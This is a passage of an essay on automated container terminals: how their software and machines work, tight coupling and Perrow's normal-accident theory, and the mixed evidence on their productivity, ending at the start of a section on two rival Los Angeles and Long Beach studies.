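# Automated port terminals and what their record implies for AI agents in interlinked infrastructure

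## How an automated container terminal works and who depends on it

A container terminal is the part of a port where containers move between ships, a storage yard, lorries and trains. The industry counts containers in twenty-foot equivalent units (TEU), so a forty-foot container counts as two. Containers are nearly identical on the outside whatever they carry, and one type of crane can lift almost all of them, which made terminals an early candidate for automation. In an automated terminal, software decides where each container goes, and some or all of the cranes and vehicles run without a driver.

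The first automated container terminal, ECT Delta in Rotterdam, opened in 1993. It introduced driverless vehicles between the quay and the stacks and driverless cranes within the stacks. According to *From Digitalization to Data-Driven Decision Making in Container Terminals* (2019), this required a seamless link between the machines and the central software that held all the work orders. Fewer than one in ten main terminals have followed so far. Automated terminals have provided more than thirty years of experience, good and bad, with software that directs heavy machinery where many separate organisations must coordinate their work.

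### One container from ship to lorry

Work on an import container at a fully automated terminal starts before the ship arrives. The shipping line sends the terminal a list of the containers to unload and their positions on board. Planners then use the terminal operating system, the software that plans where each container goes and which machine moves it, to choose a berth, assign quay cranes and reserve space in the yard. They also set the order of work, since a container deep in the hold cannot come out until the ones above it have been removed.

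Once the ship is alongside and dockworkers have unfastened the rods that secure the stacks on deck, a quay crane lifts the container ashore. The terminal operating system sends the crane its list of jobs. At most terminals a driver sits in a cab on the crane. At a few, including one in Rotterdam and one in Shanghai, an operator works the crane remotely (Knatz, Notteboom and Pallis, *Container Terminal Automation*, 2022). Some cranes have two trolleys. One carries the container from the ship to a platform on the crane, and the other lowers it to a vehicle, so a short delay on one side does not immediately stop the other.

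The vehicle is usually an automated guided vehicle, a driverless flatbed that carries containers between quay and yard. Control software beneath the terminal operating system picks the vehicle, sends it to the right crane and gives it a route. Early models followed fixed tracks in the terminal floor; newer ones use satellite positioning and batteries, and can reach six metres per second. An ordinary flatbed cannot load or unload itself, so a crane has to be free at each end of the trip. A "lift" version, however, can leave its container on a rack and drive off, and an automated straddle carrier, a tall vehicle that lifts, carries and stacks containers by driving over them, can collect one from the ground. When a large ship comes in, many vehicles of any of these types head for the same few transfer points and queue there. *Spatiotemporal Coordination of Intelligent Autonomous Vehicles in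 Automated Container Terminals* sets out to reduce this congestion.

In the common layout, the stacks stand at right angles to the quay, with vehicles from the ship at one end and lorries at the other. An automated yard crane, which spans the stack and runs on rails, picks up the container at the seaward end and puts it in the slot that the terminal operating system has reserved. If the container ends up beneath others that leave later, the crane has to move those first, and the software often has only a rough estimate of when each container will be collected. At the Altenwerder terminal in Hamburg, two cranes of different sizes work on the same stack, and the smaller passes under the larger.

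The container may sit there for days. It cannot leave until customs has cleared it, the shipping line has released it and a haulier has arranged to collect it. At many terminals the haulier must also book a time. The ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach began to develop a booking system in 2002, after state legislation aimed at lorry queues and exhaust fumes. At the gate, cameras read the markings on the lorry and container, and radio tags identify the vehicle. Notteboom, Pallis and Rodrigue say in their textbook on port economics that this equipment gets lorries through the gate much faster. The haulier must also file the documents electronically beforehand, which saves more time and reduces errors.

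The terminal operating system then sends the lorry to a bay at the landward end of the stack and orders the yard crane to fetch the container. The crane can make the trip by itself, but some terminals pass control to a person in an office, who steers by camera, for the last few inches as the container comes down on to a trailer. The lorry drives out through the gate, and the record goes to billing.

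### The software between the plan and the machine

Fraunhofer's *Terminal Operating System (TOS)* defines a TOS as a system for managing and controlling the movement and storage of cargo on and around a terminal. The TOS holds the record of every container, the map of the yard and the plan for each ship, and it produces the instructions for each move. Beneath it, an equipment control system turns those instructions into the movements of particular machines. It matches jobs to vehicles, tracks their progress and reports back. Konecranes, which sells one, advertises in *TEAMS Equipment Control System (ECS)* that its algorithms recalculate continuously and assign jobs to keep the quay cranes as productive as possible. Below that, each machine has its own controllers, motors and sensors.

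Operators draw the lines between these layers in different places. *Terminal Automation Topology according to IEC 62264 (ISA-95)*, a 2025 white paper from TIC 4.0, an industry body that writes data standards for terminals, proposes a common scheme borrowed from factory automation. Planning decides what should happen, scheduling turns the plan into a timed list of jobs, and dispatching assigns the jobs in real time, checks that they are feasible and reports problems. A planner might specify only that a container must go from block A to block B, and leave lower-level software to choose the machine.

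Terminals therefore need a rule for how much a lower layer may change. If one quay crane falls behind, for example, the dispatching software could move a job to the crane beside it. TIC 4.0 suggests labelling some data items "decision", meaning only the function that issued them can alter them, and others "proposal", meaning a later function may change them if it reports the change. The idea is sensible, but in 2025 it was still under discussion, and the industry had no agreed definition of these levels of authority.

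The industry also has no standard way to join the layers. TIC 4.0 describes automation projects as largely bespoke, so a solution from one terminal often needs substantial redesign at the next. Firewalls between the office network and the machine network can keep planning software from communicating directly with the equipment, which makes errors harder to handle. Much of the difficulty in automating a terminal therefore comes from connecting systems that work well enough on their own.

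### Semi-automated, fully automated, and how many there are

Knatz and colleagues, like most of the literature, call a terminal semi-automated if its yard cranes run without drivers but people still drive the vehicles that bring containers from the quay. A terminal is fully automated if the transport between quay and yard is driverless too. Neither definition covers the gate, where automation is cheap and widespread, or the quay crane, which nearly always has a human operator somewhere. Notteboom and colleagues add a third grade, "completely automated", for terminals that have also automated the quay crane. A terminal's grade can also fail to describe the whole site. In 2022 the Antwerp Gateway terminal, which counts as semi-automated, had automated cranes on about a third of its area and manned straddle carriers on the rest.

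By the end of the 1990s the world had two automated terminals, in Rotterdam and Singapore. Most of the others date from 2013 or later. Knatz and colleagues' list for January 2022 has 63 entries, including 18 fully automated terminals and a few terminals that had not yet opened. It counts two Spanish terminals twice and omits one in Rotterdam that the paper's text describes as fully automated, so the total is accurate to within one or two terminals.

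*Automated Container Terminals, 2025*, from Port Economics, Management and Policy, lists 76 automated terminals, or 9 percent of the roughly 850 terminals of relevant size. Fifty of the 76 are semi-automated. A companion chart on the same site gives 77. Only part of the rise from 63 to 76 is growth, because different people made the two counts and the treatment of partly automated sites varies. The automated terminals average 75 hectares, compared with 52 for all terminals, and cover nearly 15 percent of the total area.

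An automated terminal is either greenfield, meaning automated from the start, or brownfield, meaning converted from an existing terminal. Operators usually convert a terminal while ships keep calling, so they have to run the old and new systems side by side and give up some capacity until the conversion is finished.

### The parties outside the fence

Nearly every step in the container's journey depends on somebody who does not work for the terminal.

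Shipping lines need a berth at the agreed hour and a predictable departure, since a ship that leaves late is also late at its next port. The size of their ships also determines the terminal's peak workload. More than half of the terminals that Knatz and colleagues list are in ports that receive ships of over 20,000 TEU. Some lines have sister companies that run terminals, as Maersk does with APM Terminals, a large operator.

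Hauliers need the container to be within reach when the lorry arrives, because drivers do not earn while they queue. Cargo owners' and hauliers' needs also limit what a terminal can gain from running round the clock. According to GAO's *Port Infrastructure* (2024), a review by the audit office of the US Congress, a few people in the industry doubted that longer hours would help, because many hauliers do not want to come at night and warehouses may be shut. Railways need a full trainload by a fixed departure time. If the containers are late, the train leaves part-empty or holds up the line.

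Customs authorities need details of the cargo in advance and the power to stop any container for inspection. When they hold a container, the terminal has to change its planned move. The port authority is often the landlord, and in that role it needs rent, traffic and safe operation. In the United States, it is generally a state or local body that either runs the terminals or leases them to private companies. Many ports also have a port community system, a platform that automatically shares data on container movements among the organisations involved. Eight of the ten largest US container ports had adopted one when GAO reviewed them.

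TIC 4.0 reports that software suppliers struggle because requirements are not precise enough and coordination with the terminal is not close enough. A terminal cannot easily replace the supplier whose program runs its yard, and several terminals may rely on the same supplier. Knatz and colleagues note that coordination is hardest when an operator combines old and new equipment from different makers.

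Dockworkers' unions need secure jobs, safe work and a say in how the work changes. Some US labour agreements reserve particular tasks for union members, so an operator cannot automate those tasks without renegotiating. Notteboom and colleagues find that most other groups have become more accepting of automation over time, while dockworkers remain its main opponents.

The terminal has contracts with some of these parties and obligations to others, but it can give orders to almost none of them.

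### Exceptions, buffers and tight coupling

An exception is an event that the automated process was not set up to handle, so a person must step in. For example, fog can block a crane's cameras, or a container can arrive damaged or with a number that does not match the record. TIC 4.0 lists weather, equipment failures and customs delays as typical exceptions, and concedes that automation works best when conditions are predictable. A few people GAO interviewed said that, in their experience, automated equipment cannot respond to exceptions itself, and productivity falls while somebody sorts them out. For larger failures, a terminal needs some manual fallback, meaning that people can keep operations going when the software is down or wrong.

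A buffer is spare time, space or stock that lets one part carry on while another is late. *Modelling of integrated scheduling problem of capacitated equipment systems*, which takes its layout mainly from the fourth phase of the Yangshan terminal in Shanghai, allows room for two containers on each quay crane's platform and five on each rack at the yard. If a crane lands a container every two minutes and the vehicles stop coming, the platform fills in four minutes and the crane has to stop. The yard is a much larger buffer, so a ship can unload for hours while no lorries arrive. But when the yard is nearly full, a problem on the landward side also affects the quay. Improving one part of a terminal can also strain another. Notteboom and colleagues give the example of a faster gate that puts pressure on the yard.

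Where buffers are thin, the parts of a terminal are tightly coupled, so a delay or fault in one quickly reaches the others. The term comes from engineering, and the sociologist Charles Perrow made it central to his book *Normal Accidents* (1984). He explains it as "no slack or buffer or give between two items" in a passage quoted in Hidden Cove's *When accidents are normal*. According to his encyclopedia entry *Accidents, Normal*, processing in a tightly coupled system cannot wait, the steps come in a fixed order, and only one method reaches the goal. The only buffers are those that somebody designed in, whereas a loosely coupled system also has ones that happen to be available. This difference probably matters a lot in a terminal, because a driver can go round a blocked lane without anyone having planned for it, while an automated vehicle can do so only if an engineer has provided for the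 detour.

Perrow developed his theory after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. It combines coupling with what he called interactive complexity, in which parts affect one another outside the normal sequence of production, in ways that designers did not foresee and operators cannot quickly understand. An assembly line is the opposite case, since everyone can see what a stoppage halfway along will do. Complexity allows small failures to combine unexpectedly, and tight coupling spreads the result through the system. The operators at Three Mile Island could easily have handled any one of the four failures there on its own. Perrow called such accidents "normal" because he thought them inherent in the system, however hard everyone tries to be safe, and not because he thought them common.

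In Perrow's theory, complex systems need people on the spot with the freedom to act, because only they can work out what is going on, while tightly coupled systems need quick decisions from the centre. Perrow saw no clear way to have both without massive redesign, and *Getting to Catastrophe* (2012) favoured building systems out of modules so that a failure in one does not spread to the next. Slack also makes warnings easier to miss. *Normal Accident at Three Mile Island* describes how engineers at the reactor's maker had written a memo about the same mistake the operators went on to make, and the company sent it to the plants only after the accident. Perrow was careful about what he called a normal accident. He blamed Chernobyl and Fukushima on bad management, which complexity and coupling made worse, and a port breakdown may likewise have an ordinary cause. Critics, as in *Beyond Normal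 Accidents*, find him too pessimistic about what good design can do.

### Why compare ports with AI agents

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps by using software tools, with limited human direction. An agent that books freight, reorders stock or reschedules deliveries depends on other organisations' systems much as a terminal does, and its mistakes can reach them just as quickly. Ports have a long record of running software in that position, though most of it concerns programs that follow set rules on a fenced site, and an agent has far more freedom to choose its own steps. Port automation and AI agents are also starting to overlap. Davison (2026), in *Market and systems growth*, quotes Subbu Bhat of Tideworks Technology, a supplier of terminal software, who said that 43 percent of terminals were making AI investment a priority and that interest was "running well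 ahead of the foundations needed to support it".

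## Productivity of automated and conventional terminals compared

Terminal operators rarely publish how fast they work. Knatz and colleagues published a list of automated terminals in 2022 and a survey of their operators in 2023. In the 2023 paper, they note that performance data exist but are confidential or available only through expensive advisory firms. GAO also looked for data on the effects of automation and could not get any. Most comparisons of automated and conventional terminals therefore rest on interviews and questionnaires, and their results depend a good deal on whom the researchers asked.

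The comparison also depends on the measure. The usual one is moves per hour, the number of containers one quay crane loads or unloads in an hour. The gross rate includes the time a crane stands idle while assigned to a ship, and the net rate excludes stoppages. Neither reflects how many people the terminal employs. Levinson, in *Automation on the Docks*, writes that automation seems to have made most terminals more efficient if efficiency means container moves per worker hour. That is to be expected, since driverless vehicles need fewer drivers. It is much more contested whether automation lets ships leave any sooner.

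### McKinsey's 2017 survey

The best-known figures come from McKinsey's *The future of automated ports*, published in 2018. In 2017 McKinsey held a forum with the Shanghai International Port Group, just before Shanghai opened a fully automated terminal, and surveyed a little over 40 people. They worked for leading ports in China, Europe, the Middle East, Singapore and the United States, for equipment and software suppliers, and for universities, asset managers and shipping companies. More than three-quarters were senior executives or high-level managers.

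These people expected automation to cut operating costs by 25 to 55 percent and raise productivity by 10 to 35 percent. At existing automated ports, they estimated that operating costs were only 15 to 35 percent lower than at conventional ports, and that productivity was 7 to 15 percent lower. McKinsey estimated that a new automated terminal justifies its price if operating costs are 25 percent below a conventional terminal's, or if productivity is 30 percent higher and costs are 10 percent lower. Some of the reported savings exceed 25 percent, but presumably they justify the price only where productivity holds up. At some automated ports, the return on capital was up to one percentage point below the industry norm of about 8 percent.

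McKinsey collected opinions for the survey and took no measurements at the terminals. The article reports the views of respondents experienced with automation separately, so some must have had no previous experience with it. A supplier, a professor and a terminal manager may also have understood productivity differently. At the time, many of the terminals were still new, because ports had carried out more than 20 of the automation projects in the previous six years, and the most impressive Chinese results came later.

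McKinsey also quotes one executive of a global port operator, who put the average gross rate at fully automated terminals in the "low 20s" of moves per crane per hour and the rate at many conventional terminals in the "high 30s". With four cranes, a ship with 3,000 containers to move would take about 34 hours at 22 moves per hour and about 20 hours at 37. The slower terminal would need seven cranes to finish in the same time.

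The executive's gap is about 40 percent, far wider than the survey's overall 7 to 15 percent. If the automated terminal were 7 to 15 percent below a rate of 37, the same ship would leave only one and a half to three and a half hours late. Part of the difference may be that the executive compared an average for automated terminals with a figure for "many" conventional ones, which are probably the better ones. The anecdote and the survey result describe very different situations and should not be cited as confirming each other.

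### How the survey figure turned into a measurement

The change from opinion to stated fact begins in McKinsey's own article. It first reports that practitioners "think" automated ports are generally less productive, then a little later states without that qualification that "productivity actually falls, by 7 to 15 percent".

The trade press and the unions adopted the second version. Lloyd's List's *Ports are failing at automation, says McKinsey* described a stark shortfall between expectations and the "actual gains by operators". The Maritime Union of Australia (2019) told its members that people had expected productivity to rise but it fell by 7 to 15 percent. FreightWaves, a logistics news site, wrote more cautiously that executives had "indicated" that automated ports were less productive.

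Academic papers then cited the figure without mentioning that it came from a questionnaire. Knatz and colleagues write that McKinsey "concluded" that productivity was 7 to 15 percent lower for a specific sample of automated ports, as though it had compared those ports with others. A page later they give McKinsey's figure for operating cost savings as 25 to 55 percent. That is the range respondents expected, so the paper puts an expected saving beside a reported drop in productivity.

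*The Impact of Automation on the Efficiency of Port Container Terminals* (Tsagkaris and Moschovou, 2025) cites McKinsey for an "11% drop in efficiency in automated ports" and treats it as support for its own statistical result. The paper reduces McKinsey's range of 7 to 15 percent to its midpoint. It also replaces "productivity", by which the respondents probably meant crane rates, with "efficiency", which has a different, technical meaning in the paper.

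The survey may still be right, but several publications repeat its figure, and a count of studies for and against automation should include that figure only once.

### Reviews, interviews and a benchmark

*Container Port Automation* (2021), by the International Transport Forum, the OECD's transport body, assesses more broadly whether automation projects achieved their objectives. Hansa's *Case for port automation not entirely convincing* (2021) reports the results in detail. The Forum found that automated ports are "generally not more productive than their conventional counterparts", and that a port's organisation, specialisation, location and size affect its performance more than automation does. It was undecided on costs. Automation lowers the wage bill but raises the capital bill, and the balance depends on local wages and on how many workers the machines actually replace.

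The Forum also considered automation more suitable for terminals with steady, guaranteed volumes, particularly gateway terminals, which serve their own hinterland by road and rail. It considered automation less suitable for transhipment terminals, which pass containers from one ship to another, because shipping lines can move that traffic elsewhere and volumes vary more.

GAO's interviewees took the opposite view, that transhipment ports suit automation because moving containers from ship to ship is simpler than handing them to lorries and trains. Officials in Singapore named this as a key reason for automating there. Both arguments seem sound, since the first concerns how much the volume varies and the second how complicated each move is, and a terminal can be well suited to automation in one respect and badly suited in the other. Knatz and colleagues found no strong relationship between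 transhipment and automation among the terminals on their list.

For its 2024 review, GAO interviewed 25 ports and terminal operators and 9 others, including equipment suppliers and unions. It also searched for studies published since 2018 but judged that there were too few for broad conclusions. Most of those interviewed (at least 23 of the 34) said that automation can raise a terminal's capacity and make its work more efficient. A few (3 to 11) said that automated equipment may be less productive than conventional equipment. Two operators, one American and one foreign, said their automated equipment was still slower after several years of use, contrary to what they had expected.

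Another American operator had spent ten years rebuilding its conventional terminals as a single automated one. Its officials, by contrast, told GAO that the new terminal was the most productive in the country, with twice the former capacity, although its automated machines broke down more often than conventional ones. A different operator had tried remote control of its yard cranes, found the work slower and gone back to its previous method.

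GAO did not check these statements against records. They are still useful, because operators who have spent large sums on automation have little reason to exaggerate its failures. The operators who admitted to slower equipment are perhaps the most persuasive sources in the review, but there were only two of them, and GAO does not say how much slower the equipment was.

CIMNE's *No evidence to show automated container terminals are more productive* (2023) describes a study by Genís Majoral and Sergi Saurí of CENIT, a transport research centre in Barcelona. They reviewed the literature, interviewed people in the industry, compared productivity rates and used the World Bank's Container Port Performance Index, which ranks ports by how long ships spend in them. They found no evidence that automated terminals are more productive than manned ones. They blamed technology that is not ready for a setting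 as harsh and unpredictable as a port, and said terminals still struggle with the problems Rotterdam had in 1993.

A lack of evidence that automated terminals are faster does not show that they are slower. The World Bank's index also allows only a rough comparison, because it gives a whole port one score, combining automated terminals with any conventional ones nearby, and because the time a ship spends in port includes delays unrelated to cranes.

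The International Transport Workers' Federation's *Independent study by CENIT warns of problems with automation* presents a report that CENIT also wrote on commission, for the federation and the International Dockworkers Council. Both represent dockworkers, one party to the dispute. The report's conclusion about fully automated terminals is similar to that of the International Transport Forum, which had no such client. This agreement makes it less likely that the commission explains the result.

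### Statistical studies of port efficiency

Two studies apply statistics to published data on ports. Both begin with data envelopment analysis, a method that scores each port against the others. A port's efficiency score is the number of containers it handles divided by the most that any weighted mix of ports could handle with no more quay, land or equipment. A port scores 0.67 if the best mix could handle one and a half times as many containers, and 1 if no mix could handle more. Both studies then use regression to find which features of the ports go with high or low scores.

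Ghiara and Tei used this approach in 2021 and, according to Knatz and colleagues, found that automation had little effect on overall productivity and made sense only in the context of the particular port. A port's range, meaning the stretch of coast whose ports serve the same markets, mattered more.

Tsagkaris and Moschovou studied 20 Mediterranean ports that each handled at least 800,000 TEU in 2023. They counted quay length, land area, quay cranes and yard cranes as resources, and annual traffic as output. In the version of the method that compares ports with others of similar scale, the average score was 0.72, and seven ports scored 1. For the second step they used Tobit regression, which accounts for scores being capped at 1.

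Tsagkaris and Moschovou scored each port's automation between 0 and 1, and the ports that scored higher tended to be less efficient. A port one standard deviation above the average on automation had an efficiency score about 0.04 lower, or 0.08 lower if the model left out revenue. A port one standard deviation above the average in containers per ship call scored about 0.19 higher on efficiency. They suggest that some ports have bought technology without integrating it or training their staff properly. They also warn that the regression identifies associations, not causes.

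The paper's weak point is its automation index, which combines five criteria, only some of which concern machines that move containers. Others cover the use of AI in port services and participation in research projects on sustainability and innovation. The port of Alexandria is in the more advanced of the paper's two categories because of its operating software, gate system, electronic documents and digital monitoring. Piraeus, which has an efficiency score of 1, is in the lower category, partly because too little information about it was published. A port could do fairly well on this index without any driverless cranes, so the negative result is weak evidence about terminals where automated machines move the containers.

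Neither study counts workers among the resources, although Tsagkaris and Moschovou bring in traffic per worker at the second step. A terminal that handles the same traffic with the same cranes and half the staff therefore gets the same efficiency score, so the score does not reflect the main saving from automation. The method also gives a low score to a port that has built capacity ahead of demand, however fast its cranes are, and a newly automated terminal is likely to be in that position.

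### What terminal managers expected and what they got

Knatz and colleagues compared each terminal with its own plans, which avoided the problem of comparing one terminal with another. Between February and July 2021 they sent a questionnaire to the operators of the world's automated terminals and received usable answers from 32 of the 62 in operation. Most respondents were chief executives, chief operating officers or managing directors. They rated the importance of 14 possible reasons for automating on a scale from 0 to 7, then rated the benefits that followed.

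Safety was the strongest reason for automating, with an average score of 6.28. Eighteen terminals gave it the maximum score, and 19 gave the maximum to the safety improvement they achieved. Lower cost per container, less variable performance and lower labour costs came next. The same factors headed the list of benefits, so most terminals got most of what they had wanted.

Terminals fell short of expectations on measures closely related to productivity: cost per container, efficiency with larger ships, round-the-clock working and meeting shipping lines' performance targets. On cost per container, 38 percent of the operators had been slightly too optimistic. Results were better than expected for lorry turnaround, emissions and land use, though the gain on land came only from terminals in the United States and the Asia-Pacific region. None of the American terminals saved as much on labour as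 they had expected, which the paper attributes to concessions operators made to win support for automation. Overall, fully automated terminals came closer to their expectations than semi-automated ones, which casts some doubt on the view in McKinsey's survey that full automation does worst.

These answers have several limitations. Many of the managers had led the projects they were judging, and they had to recall their expectations after learning the outcome. A manager who gave a reason the maximum score could report only that the result matched that expectation or fell short of it. No Australian terminal took part, although the country had six automated ones and the national ports association tried to help. The questionnaire also left out operating data so that companies would not refuse to answer. The answers can therefore show that managers were broadly satisfied, but they include no crane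 rates.

Operators can be satisfied with automated terminals despite modest crane rates, because many want something other than speed. In The Loadstar's article *The paradoxes of port productivity*, a senior European terminal executive said the basic appeal of automation is predictability. Manual performance always varies, he said, while an automated terminal can be tuned over time, even if it starts out slower. A consultant in the same article said the real motive was the future supply of labour, because managers doubt that they will find enough dockworkers in 20 years. The article also cites an industry rule of thumb that an automated and a manual terminal cost about the same to build and run over 30 years. If so, an operator could reasonably choose automation without expecting more moves per hour.

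### Qingdao and Yangshan

The strongest contrary evidence comes from two Chinese terminals that opened in 2017. Qingdao's automated terminal started at 26.1 containers per crane per hour (Xie 2021, *Automated port moves cargo at record speed*). It set records of 47.6 in December 2020 and 52.1 in August 2021. On 22 May 2025 it set its thirteenth world record, averaging 62.62 on the Maersk ship *Cap San Lazaro*. The whole job took 10 hours and 35 minutes (Chen, *Qingdao Port Sets New World Speed Record in Container Handling*), which is roughly 660 containers per crane.

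Chen gives the 62.62 figure in "natural containers", the Chinese term for actual boxes, each counted once. China Daily's *Qingdao Port automated terminal sets 13th world record in operating efficiency* (2025) gives the same figure in TEU, in which a forty-foot container counts twice. Chen's unit is probably right, since Chinese ports commonly report crane work in natural containers. If the figure were in TEU and three in five of the containers were forty-footers, the cranes would have moved only about 39 containers per hour.

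Even so, a record describes one ship on one day. A terminal that handles hundreds of ships a year will sometimes get one with well-arranged cargo, good weather and every machine working. Its record can keep rising for years because it has had more chances, even if its average doesn't improve. McKinsey's figures, by contrast, were meant to describe ordinary performance.

*山东港口青岛港集装箱作业屡创佳绩* (宋, 2026), an article in China's *Science and Technology Daily* about the autumn holiday of 2026, reports a more routine rate of 36 containers per crane per hour, held steadily on several large ships in Qingdao's Qianwan port area. The article does not tie that rate to the automated terminal, but it does report that six large ships left that terminal an average of an hour and a half early. The rate is good, close to the "high 30s" that McKinsey's executive attributed to many conventional terminals, but well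 below 62.

Yangshan's fourth phase, off Shanghai, has a similar reputation. Shanghai Municipal Government's *Yangshan Port Phase IV boasts world-class efficiency* (2026) reports that the terminal's fastest crane handles over 60 containers per hour and that its overall efficiency is about 30 percent higher than in traditional operations. The crane figure is again a maximum, and the efficiency figure has no stated baseline and could refer to crane rates, labour or something else.

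These terminals are nonetheless evidence that automated equipment can work very fast, and Qingdao's records have more than doubled its opening rate. A survey from 2017 could not have captured that. But it also matters what the two sites had in their favour:

- Both began as automated terminals, so nobody had to fit new machines around a working one. At Hamburg's Burchardkai terminal, in The Loadstar's account, the operator had spent 12 years on its conversion and had installed 19 of 24 automated yard blocks.
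- Yangshan has plenty of equipment. Its 29 quay cranes have 155 automated guided vehicles and 121 yard cranes behind them, or about five vehicles and four yard cranes for each quay crane.
- Chinese ports are often near the start of a ship's route. The executive who spoke to The Loadstar said that they have none of Europe's trouble with late ships, which come in the wrong order and upset the plan.
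- Both handle large ships with many containers to move. Tsagkaris and Moschovou found that containers per call had the strongest link to efficiency of anything they tested, and a long run of work on one ship spreads the time lost in starting and finishing.
- Neither project had to justify itself only as a way of moving containers. Knatz and colleagues describe Yangshan's fourth phase as a demonstration project for Shanghai's port and for ZPMC, the local crane maker. Two Chinese terminals in their survey rated public subsidies as a major reason to automate.

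The software may be the hardest of these advantages to copy. Shanghai wrote its own control system for Yangshan, and China Daily attributes Qingdao's 2025 record to integrating the terminal's planning software with its equipment-control software. At many terminals, the two come from different suppliers, who have to negotiate every change.

### Why live results fall short of simulation

Planners generally test an automated terminal's design in simulation before construction, and the simulated terminals tend to perform better than the real ones. One cause of lost time is waiting at the handover between a vehicle and a crane.

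An ordinary automated guided vehicle has to meet a crane at each end of its trip, and whichever arrives first waits for the other. Vehicles that can leave their containers on racks avoid much of the wait at the yard, because the crane can collect the containers later.

A rough calculation with assumed figures shows why a couple of minutes matter. If a quay crane has five vehicles and a round trip takes eight minutes plus a two-minute wait, each vehicle returns every ten minutes, and the five can serve 30 moves per hour. With a half-minute wait, they can serve about 35. The real gain would probably be smaller, because once the vehicles are fast enough, the quay crane, the yard or something else limits the rate. But even an increase from 22 to 25 moves per hour per crane would let the ship with 3,000 containers and four cranes leave after about 30 hours instead of 34.

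Live terminals lose part of such gains to delays that the model leaves out. The rack helps as long as the yard crane empties it. If a fault or a misplaced container stops the crane and a vehicle arrives every two minutes, a rack with room for five containers fills in ten minutes, and vehicles then queue as before. According to McKinsey's article, automated ports, unlike conventional ones, cannot contain a problem within one step of the process. In the terms of the previous section, they are more tightly coupled, and the average length of a delay matters less than how often a long delay fills the buffer.

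Knatz and colleagues report that the TraPac terminal in Los Angeles planned for 27 moves per crane per hour but at first achieved only 20, because it had too few of the vehicles that carry containers to the yard. More equipment was expected to narrow the gap.

Too little volume can also hold back an automated terminal. APM Terminals, which had run both a conventional and a fully automated terminal in Rotterdam, acknowledged that the automated one had not matched the older one's productivity. The company blamed the 86-hectare site, which it said was too small to bring in the volumes that automation needs, and added that staff still did some work by hand that machines should have done. It planned to expand the terminal to 180 hectares. This is one of the better comparisons available because the operator and city were the same, but the explanation comes from a company with a large investment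 to defend.

Another loss occurs at the quay crane. A terminal manager told Knatz and colleagues, on condition of anonymity, that cranes operated from a remote control room take 20 to 30 percent longer per cycle than cranes with a driver on board. This would reduce a crane's rate from 30 moves per hour to between 23 and 25. The slowdown alone would account for much of the difference between an ordinary conventional terminal and the "low 20s", but the estimate comes from one manager, and the International Transport Forum found mixed results for remote operation.

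Other causes have less to do with machinery. More than 60 percent of the operators in McKinsey's survey agreed that ports with many exceptions had probably automated their manual procedures without simplifying them first. Operators also told McKinsey that poor data made it hard to diagnose problems, and that even experienced engineers could need up to five years of training. A normal project produces 3,000 to 5,000 incident logs and takes months to settle down. A terminal whose business plan assumes the simulated crane rate from opening day has usually left no time to train engineers and resolve these problems.

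### Site selection and labour costs

Operators automate terminals where they think it will pay, and this affects every comparison above. One GAO interviewee estimated that a terminal needs at least 2.5 to 3 million TEU a year to have a chance of recovering the investment. A few said that recovery could take 10 to 20 years or more, about as long as the equipment lasts. Large, busy ports also have other advantages, such as bigger ships and deeper water, and a simple comparison would attribute the effects of these advantages to automation.

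The bias can also make automated terminals look worse than they are, because some operators automate to cope with a difficult site. One American operator told GAO that the land available for its expansion was small and narrow, so it needed denser stacks to earn a return, and automated cranes can stack containers closer together. Such a terminal may have slow quay cranes and still be a success, because without automation it would have had less room for containers. Comparing its crane rate with that of a spacious conventional terminal would leave out this gain in capacity.

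The savings from automation also depend on labour costs. Dock labour can account for as much as half of a conventional terminal's operating costs, according to Knatz and colleagues, but the share varies with the country and the terms of the union agreement. Automation may pay off even with slower cranes if wages are high and the operator can reduce its crews, but it saves much less if an agreement fixes the number of workers. McKinsey's range for savings in operating costs, 15 to 35 percent, combines answers from China, Europe, the Middle East, Singapore and the United States, so a single terminal probably could not use it to forecast its own savings.

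A better comparison would record crane rates, staffing and ship sizes at the same terminals for several years before and after automation, and at similar terminals that stayed conventional. The International Transport Forum has asked operators to publish their evaluations, though few do. Los Angeles and Long Beach come close to allowing such a comparison because automated and conventional terminals operate there side by side, but the Los Angeles Daily News reported that two rival studies of those terminals reached sharply different conclusions.

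## Los Angeles and Long Beach: two studies of the same automated terminals

The ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach lie side by side on San Pedro Bay in Southern California and together handle more containers than any other port complex in the United States. Two of their terminals are fully automated. TraPac, in Los Angeles, introduced its first automated machines in 2014. Long Beach Container Terminal (LBCT) followed in 2016 and completed its project in 2021. The ten or eleven other terminals (sources count them differently) serve the same region under the same union contract. Two rival studies, both published in 2022, compare the automated terminals with the others.

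Each study had a sponsor with a stake in its findings. The International Longshore and Warehouse Union (ILWU) represents dockworkers on the West Coast, and the Pacific Maritime Association bargains for the shipping lines and terminal operators. Their contract was due to expire on 1 July 2022. Saraiva (2022), in *West Coast Port Employers Laud Automation Ahead of Labor Talks*, reported that the employers released their study a week before talks began. The union-funded study came out on 30 June.

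### The employers' study

In *Terminal Automation in Southern California*, Nacht and Henry argue that automation let the terminals move more cargo and gave dockworkers more work. Michael Nacht is a professor of public policy at Berkeley and a former US assistant secretary of defense. The Pacific Maritime Association commissioned the study and supplied much of its data, and the two ports supplied the rest.

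To assess jobs, Nacht and Henry compare paid hours in 2021 with those in 2015, which they call the last year before automated operations. Hours rose by 31.5 percent at the two automated terminals and by 13.9 percent at the conventional terminals in the same ports, while the number of containers at the automated terminals more than doubled. The hours exclude mechanics and port guards. Excluding mechanics probably weakens the employers' case, because automation ought to create maintenance work.

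Nacht and Henry compare throughput per acre from January 2020 to February 2022. The automated terminals averaged 510 TEU per acre, presumably per month, and the conventional ones about 350, a difference they put at 44 percent. This is the study's strongest result because it allows for the size of each terminal and comes from a period when ships were queuing offshore, so the conventional terminals were not short of cargo. However, it does not separate the effect of automation from that of other spending on the sites. Long Beach put $1.4 billion into infrastructure for LBCT, and a conventional terminal with that much new infrastructure might also have handled more per acre.

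Nacht and Henry's claim that the automated terminals processed containers "twice as fast" as the others is based on a chart by the consultancy Martin Associates. The chart plots TEU per hour of union labour, which measures labour saved, not speed at the quay. The study gives no moves per hour for the quay cranes, so it does not contradict the surveys that found automated cranes slower.

*Running interference* (Tirschwell, 2026), an article in the trade magazine Journal of Commerce, reports that throughput at the automated terminals was 44 percent higher, but omits the qualification "per acre". It also describes the study as recent, though the study was four years old. McKinsey's survey figure lost its qualification in a similar way.

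### The union-funded study

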